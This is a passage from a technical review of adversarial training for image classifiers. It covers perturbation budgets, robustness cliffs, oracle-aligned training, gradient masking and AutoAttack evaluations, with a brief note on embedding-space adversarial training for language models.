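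Removing normalisation layers altogether can reduce the loss of clean accuracy much further. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* reports that, after adversarial training, a ResNet-50 without these layers had 74.06% clean accuracy and 23.56% accuracy under PGD, compared with 59.28% and 13.57% for one with batch normalisation.

Some critics think the min-max formulation is part of the problem. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue that methods in which attacker and defender compete over the same loss have not produced enough robustness and suffer from robust overfitting. They would give the two sides different objectives, because an attacker wants a wrong answer, and the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy is not always the one most likely to produce it.

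## Robustness at perturbation sizes other than the training size

An attacker can use a different perturbation budget (ε) from the one the defender trained for. Kurakin and colleagues observed that when they kept ε fixed during training, their networks became robust "only to that specific value". They give no figures for this effect. A year later, Mądry and colleagues also trained at a fixed ε and found that their networks did at least as well at every smaller budget.

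### Random budgets in single-step training

Kurakin and colleagues addressed this problem by drawing a new ε for every altered image. They got their best results by sampling from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 8 pixel levels, truncated at two standard deviations, and taking the absolute value. Every ε therefore lies between 0 and 16, and small values are the most common. About 40% of the draws are below 4, 72% are below 8, and 9% are above 12.

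The Inception v3 trained with random budgets did about equally well at every budget from 2 to 16 under the single-step attack used in training. This fits the claim that random budgets solve the problem of networks being robust only at the training size, but there is no fixed-ε network to compare it with. In 2026, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* still mixed budgets in training.

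### Why a fixed budget worked with PGD

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a perturbation budget of 0.3 and a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 pixel levels, then attacked each with PGD at a range of budgets. At budgets below the one used in training, accuracy was the same as at the training budget or higher. On MNIST, accuracy fell sharply at budgets just above 0.3.

The result for smaller budgets is expected if PGD comes close to solving the inner maximisation. The smaller ball lies inside the larger one, so a network with a low worst-case loss at ε also has a low worst-case loss at every smaller budget. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) state in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that, for linear classifiers, the weights that are robust at a larger budget are a subset of those that are robust at a smaller one. Their argument relies only on one ball containing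 the other, so it also applies to deep networks.

Single-step training doesn't compute this maximum, because FGSM moves nearly every pixel by exactly ε and so tests only one corner of the box. The loss may be higher at a point nearer the image, as in the sine example, where a step of 0.5 gives a higher loss than a step of 1. A smaller attack can then do more harm than the one used in training. PGD takes small steps from random starting points and is much more likely to find these higher losses.

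This probably explains why the two groups got different results, though neither tested it. The CIFAR-10 experiments of Kim and colleagues and of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli come close to a test, since in both, partial steps fooled some networks trained on single-step attacks more easily than full steps did.

In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network only on FGSM images with a budget of 8. It classified 99.1% of such images correctly but only 55.2% of clean images (ε = 0). Label leaking explains the high accuracy on FGSM images, but the low clean accuracy suggests that the network had learned little about images closer to the original. When Wang and Zhang added uniform random noise before the gradient step, which spreads the training images through the ball, clean accuracy rose to 89.8%. Training without noise doesn't always lower clean accuracy this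 much, because a network they trained without it on the least-likely-class attack kept 92.6%.

Training with random budgets adds points only along the line from the clean image to the corner that FGSM chooses, so it does not cover the rest of the box of allowed perturbations. This would explain why the network Kurakin and colleagues trained with random budgets still did badly under an iterative attack at ε = 2, well inside its training range.

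### Above the training budget

The min-max objective puts no limit on the loss outside the perturbation ball, so a network can place its decision boundary just beyond the edge. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, tested networks at and above their training budgets with a 200-step PGD attack. An MNIST network trained at 0.3 had 91% accuracy at that budget and 15% at 0.4. A CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 had 53% accuracy at 8/255, 18% at 16/255 and 1% at 32/255. The MNIST network lost more accuracy when the attack budget grew by a third than the CIFAR-10 network did when it doubled.

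Shaeiri and colleagues solved two simplified problems exactly, and their solutions suggest why. In the first, every pixel is 0 or 1, and each image is its class's typical pattern with some pixels flipped at random. The best robust classifier rounds each pixel and compares the result with the two classes' patterns. Any budget below 0.5 leaves the rounded image unchanged, so the attack has no effect. At 0.5, the attacker can set every pixel to 0.5, which removes all information about the class, and accuracy drops to 50% if the two classes are equally common.

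In the second problem, two classes form round clouds with a normal distribution. If D is the distance between their centres, σ their spread and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, the lowest possible error against an ℓ2 budget ε is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2\varepsilon-D}{2\sigma}\right)$$

With D = 4σ, the error rises gradually, from 2.3% on clean inputs to 15.9% at ε = σ and 50% at ε = 2σ.

MNIST resembles the first problem because its pixels are nearly black or white, and CIFAR-10 is closer to the second. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had learned something like the rounding rule, since its first layer cut off pixel values below a threshold. The threshold had to be above 0.3 to block the training attack, but training did not reward raising it further, which may be why accuracy collapses well before 0.5.

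Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) call such a drop a "robustness cliff" in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* and propose an adaptive ε to avoid it. During training, their attack starts with a small budget and multiplies it by a constant every five iterations, stopping when the network misclassifies the image or after 50 iterations. The budget starts at 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and grows by a factor of 1.5 up to 0.38. On MNIST it starts at 0.1 and grows by a factor of 1.4 up to 2.1. Easily attacked images get small perturbations, so the network doesn't have to train on changes that no classifier could withstand.

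These budgets are Wasserstein distances, which measure how much brightness moves between pixels and how far. A distance of 0.1 means moving 10% of an image's total brightness by one pixel. At that distance, a CIFAR-10 network had 76% accuracy after adaptive training, compared with 3% after ordinary training. Adaptive training lowered clean accuracy from 94.7% to 80.7%. Wong and colleagues did not train a network at a fixed budget for comparison, so the results show that training against this attack works but not that the adaptive ε prevents the sharp drop in accuracy.

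### Training at large budgets

Training a network on larger perturbations to make it resist them can fail completely. Shaeiri and colleagues found that the training loss on MNIST stopped falling once ε was above about 0.35. Changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate or attack settings didn't help much.

Liu and colleagues use linear classifiers to explain part of the difficulty. When the budget is large enough, the best linear classifier gives the same output for every input. Suppose images have a single pixel, with value 0.7 in one class and 0.3 in the other, and the classifier's score is w(x − 0.5). With a positive w, the margin under an attack of size ε is w(0.2 − ε). At ε = 0.1, a larger w gives a larger margin and a lower loss. At ε = 0.3, the margin is negative for every positive w and even lower for a negative w of the same size, so the loss is lowest at w = 0, where every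 image gets the same score.

A deep network usually starts with small weights, so at first it gives nearly the same output for every input. Liu and colleagues followed the first 2,000 weight updates on CIFAR-10 and found that with larger perturbation budgets, the gradients were smaller, the weights moved less, and the training error fell more slowly. In narrow networks, all the units in a layer could also end up outputting zero for every image, which blocks the gradient to earlier layers and makes the network's output constant.

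Large budgets cause a different problem late in training. Under smoothness assumptions, Liu and colleagues show that the gradients of the worst-case loss at two nearby sets of weights satisfy

$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

The constants L_θθ and L_θx limit how fast the weight gradient changes with the weights and with the image, respectively. The L_θθ term goes to zero as the two sets of weights get closer, but the L_θx term does not. A small weight update can move the worst perturbation from one side of the ball to the other, a distance of up to 2ε, and the gradient can jump accordingly. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the gradients at the end of training were larger at larger budgets, so the weights kept fluctuating instead of settling.

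#### Starting from a smaller budget

Shaeiri and colleagues overcame the stall by starting from a network already adversarially trained at a smaller ε. After five epochs at ε = 0.4, an MNIST network previously trained at 0.3 had 90% accuracy at 0.4, 94% at 0.3, and still 98% on clean images. Starting from a network trained only on clean images didn't work. Raising ε from zero by 0.01 per epoch gave almost the same result on MNIST, with 91% accuracy at 0.4.

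On CIFAR-10, gradual increases gave either poor robust accuracy or overfitting, but five epochs at a larger budget did help.

| Training budget on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Training at 16/255 nearly doubled accuracy at that budget but reduced clean accuracy by 12 percentage points. Training at 32/255 left the network with little accuracy at any budget, and an accuracy of 16% is not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

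Training on MNIST does not always stall. Liu and colleagues trained a small network at a constant ε of 0.4 from the start and reached 91.4% accuracy under PGD. Increasing the budget gradually to 0.4 made training work over a wider range of learning rates. A cosine schedule, which raises ε slowly at first and at the end, gave 93.4% accuracy under PGD. Under Square, a random-search attack that uses no gradients, accuracy was 83.2% with the cosine schedule and 80.4% with the constant budget.

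Their schedules also helped on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where constant training already works. A linear increase raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 42.7% to 44.3% under a strong version of PGD. In a VGG network, it raised clean accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged.

### How large a budget can be

If two images of different classes differ by at most 2ε at every pixel, the image halfway between them is within ε of both. A classifier can give that image only one label, so it can't be robust at ε on both originals. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so the best possible robust accuracy is the share of the most common class, about 11% on the MNIST test set.

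Shaeiri and colleagues trained an MNIST network at a perturbation size of 0.5, starting from one trained at 0.3, and measured 80% accuracy under the attack used in training. That attack was too weak to reveal the network's vulnerability. A version with smaller steps and 1,000 iterations reduced accuracy to 30%, and one with 2,000 steps that followed the gradient itself instead of its sign reduced it to between 14% and 20%. These stronger attacks hardly affected the network trained at 0.4.

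They then repeated the training with a budget of 0.5 and a stronger PGD attack of 200 small steps. The final training loss rose from 0.6 to 1.2, and accuracy under that attack was 30% instead of 80%. The first network had adapted to a weak multi-step attack, much as FGSM-trained networks adapt to a single step. PGD training can therefore fail in the same way as FGSM training if the budget is large and the attack's steps are too coarse.

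For photographs, the budget becomes questionable well below the size at which every image can be turned grey. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) shows a CIFAR-10 frog that looks partly like a deer after a perturbation of 16/255. At 32/255, many perturbations change what a person would say the picture shows. Training on such an image with its original label teaches the network a wrong label.

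Whether a perturbation changes the recognisable subject of an image depends on more than the size of the perturbation. Attacks on an adversarially trained network tend to add features of another class, while attacks on an ordinary network, or attacks by random search, can use the same budget and leave the subject recognisable. The image's contrast also matters, and in the examples Addepalli and colleagues show, high-contrast images keep their subject at budgets that change the subject of low-contrast ones.

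### Choosing a training budget

Mądry and colleagues tested one network at several perturbation budgets. Choosing a training budget requires comparing networks trained at different budgets, and one trained at a larger budget can be worse at every perturbation size. Addepalli and colleagues trained the same small ResNet-18 at 8/255 and 16/255 with several methods. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is TRADES with an extra step that perturbs the weights to make the loss flatter. Friendly adversarial training stops each attack soon after it succeeds. The table shows results against AutoAttack at 8/255 and a 100-step gradient attack at 16/255.

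| Method | Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.9% | 19.7% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.6% | 15.9% |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 84.4% | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Friendly | 16/255 | 75.3% | 47.3% | 22.9% |

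With TRADES and AWP, networks trained at 16/255 were less robust, even at 16/255, than those trained at 8/255. This is consistent with the nesting of the balls, because every network in the table is still more accurate at 8/255 than at 16/255. Nesting doesn't guarantee that training at the larger budget will produce good weights. With PGD training, the larger budget did raise accuracy at 16/255 by 11 points, but it lowered clean accuracy by 16 points and slightly reduced robustness at 8/255.

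Four years earlier, Wang and Zhang had found that a network can be more robust when its training budget is smaller than the test budget. Their bilateral method starts from a random perturbation of the image, takes one gradient step towards the most likely wrong class, and also shifts some of the label's probability to other classes. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 pixel levels and tested all of them at 8. The network trained at 4 was the most robust. Under a 200-step PGD attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss, its accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 51.7% for the network trained at 8. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 93.0% compared with 90.8%. Longer training widened the gap under attack to 60.3% against 53.6%.

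The TRADES figures make the direction of this result plausible, but the accuracies are doubtful. Wang and Zhang designed the method to make the gradient with respect to the image small, and all their white-box attacks follow that gradient, so a network can withstand them without being robust. They ran transfer attacks only on networks trained at 8, and these were weaker than the white-box attacks. Four years later, a leading method that used no extra data reached 58.0% under AutoAttack with a larger network, so 60% from single-step training at half the test budget is suspect.

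### Oracle-aligned training

That later method is oracle-aligned adversarial training (OA-AT), which Addepalli and colleagues developed to train at 16/255 without insisting on labels that no longer fit. The "oracle" is a person looking at the image. Training goes through these stages:

1. For the first quarter of training, the attack uses a quarter of the final budget.
2. The budget then rises steadily to its final value at the last epoch.
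3. Up to three quarters of the final budget, the network learns to give the altered image the same class probabilities as the clean one.
4. Above that, training alternates between two kinds of attack.

One kind of adversarial image is generated with a penalty on visible change, measured by LPIPS. This distance is computed from a neural network's internal features and matches human judgements of similarity fairly well. Since these images should still show the original subject, the network being trained learns to treat them like the clean image. The other kind is generated without the penalty and may no longer show the original subject. Its training target mixes the network's predictions for the clean image and for an image altered at least as strongly, so the prediction can shift somewhat.

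On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with OA-AT had 80.2% clean accuracy, 50.9% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 22.1% at 16/255. The best AWP network had 80.5%, 49.9% and 19.2% on the same measures. In a wider network, switching from AWP to OA-AT raised AutoAttack accuracy from 56.2% to 58.0% at 8/255 and from 23.1% to 26.6% at 16/255, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Both methods took a little over seven hours to train the ResNet-18 on one GPU.

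The special treatment of changed images accounts for less of this robustness than the method's name suggests. When Addepalli and colleagues removed both the LPIPS penalty and the mixed targets, accuracy under the 100-step attack fell from 51.4% to 50.5% at 8/255 and rose from 22.7% to 24.9% at 16/255. Clean accuracy fell more, from 80.2% to 77.2%. Even this reduced version was far more robust than AWP trained at 16/255, so most of the robustness probably comes from the rising budget and the other training changes.

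### Budgets that differ between images

Some images lie closer to another class than others do, which suggests giving each image its own budget. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that a uniform ε forces wide margins around images that are naturally close to a boundary, which reduces accuracy on clean images. Their method stores a budget εᵢ for each training image. According to *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023), the method raises an image's budget after each epoch if the attack at the current size failed and lowers it if the attack succeeded. Balaji and colleagues report higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with a marginal drop in robustness.

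Max-margin adversarial training, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2020, works directly with the distance d_θ(x, y) from an image to the decision boundary. It minimises

$$\sum_{i\in S^+}\max\{0,\; d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\} \;+\; \beta\sum_{j\in S^-} L(\theta,x_j,y_j)$$

S⁺ contains the images the network classifies correctly, and S⁻ contains those it misclassifies. For an image in S⁺, training moves the decision boundary away until it is d_max from the image. For an image in S⁻, which has no margin to widen, training lowers the ordinary loss on the clean image. The distance to the boundary has no simple formula, so the program estimates it with PGD and a line search. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also describes customised adversarial training, which adapts ε to each image and softens the label accordingly to avoid overconfident predictions.

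One can also drop the budget and charge the attacker for the size of the change. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, train on perturbations that solve

$$\max_\delta \; \ell(\theta,x+\delta,y) - \lambda\|\delta\|_2$$

where ℓ is Carlini and Wagner's loss. Images that the network classifies confidently get large perturbations, and those that it confidently misclassifies get almost none. The weight λ also has a useful interpretation. At the solution, it equals the rate at which the highest loss would rise if a budget of that size grew slightly. Using the same λ for every image therefore limits how steeply the loss rises just beyond the perturbations seen in training, which is where a robustness cliff would be.

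Azizmalayeri and Rohban tested this on attacks not used in training, after adjusting all the methods to have similar clean accuracy. Average accuracy was 5.9% higher than with the best comparable method on CIFAR-10 and 3.2% higher on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The interpretation of λ is exact only if the attack finds the maximum. In practice they run a few gradient steps and raise λ during the attack, so the theory motivates the method more than it guarantees the results.

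### Other ways of measuring a perturbation

Training against one norm guarantees little robustness in another. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains all ℓ2 perturbations only up to length 0.031, while the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Networks often resist perturbations outside this guarantee. Addepalli and colleagues trained their wider networks only on ℓ∞ perturbations and tested them against three other norms: ℓ2, ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and ℓ0 (the number of changed pixels).

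| Attack on CIFAR-10 | AWP | OA-AT |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.2% | 58.0% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 60.7% | 64.1% |
| ℓ2, 1 | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| ℓ1, 5 | 37.3% | 45.7% |
| ℓ0, 7 pixels | 39.1% | 44.4% |

Robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations can carry over to Wasserstein attacks, which move brightness between pixels. Wong and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with certified ℓ∞ robustness at 2/255. At a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, its accuracy fell from 66% to 61%, while an ordinary network had 3% accuracy. But converting MNIST images to pure black and white, which works well against ℓ∞ attacks, gave hardly any protection against the Wasserstein attack.

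The ℓ2 results on MNIST need more caution. Mądry and colleagues report good accuracy for their ℓ∞-trained network at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, and add that perturbations of this size could confuse a person. A budget of 4.5 is enough to change 20 pixels from black to white, since 4.5² is about 20. A threshold in the first layer does not block changes this large, but black pixels below the threshold have zero gradient, so PGD may have missed many perturbations that would have worked. The same doubt applies to the results of Shaeiri and colleagues, who measured about 60% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 5 for their network trained at 0.4, and 30% for one trained at 0.3.

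A defender who wants robustness under several norms can train on perturbations from all of them. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that in a simple statistical setting, robustness to one kind of perturbation must come at the expense of robustness to another. In its experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, no network trained on several kinds matched the networks trained on each kind alone. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* merges the attacks into one, which at each step takes whichever of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps raises the loss most. Azizmalayeri and Rohban point out that the robustness from such training still doesn't extend to subtle changes that no norm bound describes.

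### Budgets for language models

A prompt consists of separate tokens, so it cannot change by a small amount in the way a pixel can. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) instead perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts its tokens. Training on these perturbations made five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters much more resistant to attacks that rewrite the prompt in actual text. Replacing a token can move its embedding beyond the training budget, so this too is robustness to changes the training did not cover. The budget is harder to interpret than for images, because embeddings have different scales in different models and a person cannot look at a perturbed embedding to check that its meaning is unchanged.

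## How the choice of attack changes measured robustness

A network's accuracy under any attack is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss perturbations that cause misclassification. The better the evaluator searches for them, the closer the bound is to the true value.

Different attacks often succeed on different images, so even the lowest accuracy measured under any single attack can greatly overstate robustness. If one attack leaves 60% of the images correctly classified and another leaves 55%, the two together may leave as little as 15%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends running many attacks and keeping the most harmful result for each image.

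### More steps, more starts and other losses

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) measured how much a stronger attack can change a defence's measured accuracy. Their tests included logit squeezing, a low-compute method from Kannan and colleagues that adds noise to the training images and penalises large class scores. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images at a budget of 0.3, or 76.5 pixel levels.

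| Attack | Logit squeezing | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps of 2.55 levels, one start | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| PGD, 200 steps of 50 levels, one start | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| PGD, 200 steps of 50 levels, 10,000 starts | 5.0% | 88.0% |
| SPSA, 200 steps, one start | 54.1% | 92.9% |

Using more and larger attack steps removed nearly half of the apparent robustness of the network trained with logit squeezing, and adding restarts removed most of the rest. This network's loss has many local maxima around the images, and large steps probably help the attack get past them. The same changes to the attack lowered the accuracy of the PGD-trained network by only seven percentage points.

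Restarts matter most when few starting points lead to a harmful perturbation. If one starting point in a thousand succeeds on an image, a single run will almost always fail, but the probability that at least one of 10,000 runs succeeds is above 99.99%. Mosbach and colleagues found images like this when they plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs.

SPSA estimates the gradient from the loss at many random points near the current image, instead of using backpropagation. This helps when backpropagation gives a gradient that is zero or wrong. SPSA can still get stuck at a local maximum, and here it did worse than PGD with a well-chosen step size.

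Changing the loss function helps when the gradient of the cross-entropy vanishes. If z_i is the score for class i and p_i its probability, that gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Every term in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks to zero as the probability of the true class y approaches one. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Its probability is 87%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the predictions the same, but the probabilities of the other classes become so small that the computer rounds them to zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

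Croce and Hein avoid this with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which they introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. In the example, the ratio is −2/4 = −0.5, with or without the factor of 100. One CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy kept 79.7% accuracy under a version of PGD that used the cross-entropy loss, but only 44.5% when the attack used the DLR loss.

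### The case of adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between the class scores of a clean image and its altered version, which ordinary adversarial training does not link. On ImageNet, at a budget of 16 pixel levels, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy for Inception v3 and 30.2% for a ResNet-101. Each figure was the lowest accuracy across eight attacks, none of which took more than ten steps.

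Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018). Raising the number of attack steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100 significantly lowered the network's accuracy. They then ran their own PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps.

| Attack on ImageNet, ε = 16 | Accuracy |
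|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues, random or least likely target class, up to 10 steps | 27.9% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, random target class, up to 1,000 steps | 0.6% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, any wrong class, up to 1,000 steps | 0.1% |

With a random target class, the attack made the network predict that class for 98.6% of the images. Plots showed that logit pairing sometimes lowered the loss near the image and made the loss surface bumpier. The attack therefore needed more steps than it would on an ordinary network, but it still succeeded.

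Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that the figures in their paper came from other, unreleased networks. The refutation was also narrower than the original claim. According to Mosbach and colleagues, the released network was trained to classify only clean images, with the pairing penalty added, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining the penalty with PGD training.

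Mosbach and colleagues tested that combination on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, again with random target classes and a budget of 16.

| Training | Clean | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing without PGD training (released network) | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half clean, half PGD | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half clean, half PGD, with logit pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
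| PGD only | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| PGD only, with logit pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released network looks the most robust of the five under the ten-step attack but is the least robust under the strongest attack. Adding logit pairing to training on mixed batches raised robust accuracy by four points. Adding it to training on PGD images alone raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether even these gains were real or came from a distorted loss surface.

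The reply about unreleased networks is hard to test, but Xie and Yuille trained their own ImageNet network with the published settings, and it also lost nearly all its accuracy under a long attack. The 27.9% originally claimed was therefore almost certainly measured with an attack that stopped too early.

### Signs of gradient masking

An evaluator can often detect a failing attack without knowing a better one, because some results are impossible if the attack works properly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five such signs in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*:

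- A black-box attack does more harm than a white-box attack, although a white-box attacker could have used it too. The gradient is then misleading.
- A single-step attack does more harm than an iterative one. The iterative attack has more information and could have taken the same single step, so it has probably got stuck at a local maximum.
- Accuracy stays level or rises as ε grows. The larger ball contains the smaller one, so a much larger budget should lower accuracy clearly.
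- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace the image with one of another class.
- Random sampling finds harmful perturbations that the gradient attack missed. If 100,000 random points in the ball include one, a working search should find one too.

The single-step network of Kurakin and colleagues shows two of these signs of masking. Its accuracy under the single-step attack rose with ε, and adversarial examples transferred from other networks fooled it more often than examples generated on the network itself. It doesn't show the second sign, because an iterative attack breaks it easily, so an evaluator who looked only for that sign would have missed the masking.

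Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row changes in jumps, so the encoding has no useful gradient. When combined with adversarial training, the defence had a published accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack designed for it, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, but only 67% under a transfer attack. This gap was an early sign that the white-box result overstated the defence's robustness.

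Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke the thermometer encoding defense with an attack that used the real encoding in the forward pass and a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% they report for PGD training without the encoding. The encoding had made the network less robust, probably because the network had been trained against a weak attack.

Other defences randomise the input or the network, so each gradient reflects only one random choice. One of them randomly resized and padded ImageNet images. Its designers considered an attack over all possible resizings and paddings computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples of them and lowered accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

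"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradients being unusable to an attacker. Its attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, but could not lower the reported accuracy of the other two, PGD training and the cascade training of Na and colleagues. Cascade training had claimed much lower accuracy, about 15% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.015, compared with over 70% for PGD training.

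A defence that shows none of the five signs may still have unsound gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but evaluators began to use it as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to this practice, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network. The signs remain useful as a quick warning. For example, *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, compares white-box with black-box results as part of a preliminary check.

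### AutoAttack

Many published evaluations failed because the researchers had to choose the attack's settings themselves. Croce and Hein removed that choice with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same settings on every network:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also towards nine classes.
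4. Square, a random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

Auto-PGD adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, enough to cross the whole perturbation ball. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. AutoAttack runs four attacks, including two versions of Auto-PGD, and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail on it.

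Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one of them, and for that one the result was only 0.03 points higher. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, at 8/255 or 0.031:

| Network | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
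| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| PGD training with early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | 58% | 53.4% |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| Free adversarial training (Shafahi and colleagues) | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| Max-margin training (Ding and colleagues) | 47.2% | 41.4% |
| Wang and Zhang, first network | 58.6% | 29.4% |
| Wang and Zhang, second network | 66.9% | 26.9% |

The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points of robust accuracy under stronger attacks, while several defences reported as improvements on it turned out to be much less robust. Early stopping still matches TRADES, so the finding of Rice and colleagues still holds. Wang and Zhang's networks had seemed more robust than PGD-trained ones while keeping almost 93% clean accuracy, but most of that apparent robustness was due to testing with weak attacks.

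The separate results of the four attacks also show where gradients are unreliable. On CIFAR-10, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.3% accuracy under the best gradient attack and 53.1% under Square, as expected if the gradients are useful. On MNIST, their PGD-trained network kept 90.6% under the gradient attacks but only 88.6% under Square, probably because thresholds in its first layer block the gradient for dark pixels. Square was the strongest of the four attacks on all nine MNIST networks tested.

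A short PGD attack can make the weaker of two defenses look more robust, even when AutoAttack ranks them correctly. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same small CIFAR-10 network with more than twenty methods and no extra data. Under ten-step PGD, a fast method called LIET had higher accuracy than PGD training with averaged weights (56.7% vs. 55.1%), but under AutoAttack its accuracy was slightly lower (50.0% vs. 50.5%).

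Another method, ELLE, averaged 50.7% accuracy over three runs under ten-step PGD and 32.5% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack results had a standard deviation of 25 points, which suggests that two runs had ordinary robustness and the third almost none. If so, the third network would still have had an accuracy of about 37% under 50-step PGD.

AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and because its settings are fixed, a defence can be designed that resists its four attacks but not others. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after studying the particular defence.

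### Exact verification

For a small enough network, a verifier can compute the true robust accuracy instead of a bound. Wong, Rice and Kolter did this for small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The verified accuracy was 96.8% after FGSM training with a random start and 96.7% after PGD training. No attack within that budget can lower these networks' accuracy below those figures.

A ReLU unit either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. An exact verifier can treat a unit as linear if it stays in one of these states throughout the perturbation ball, but has to consider both states if the unit can switch. With 20 units that can switch, there are about a million combinations, and with 100 there are about 10³⁰. Solvers rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but the worst-case number to check still doubles with every such unit. Larger networks have far more units, and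 larger budgets let more of them switch, so exact verification is limited to small networks and small perturbations.

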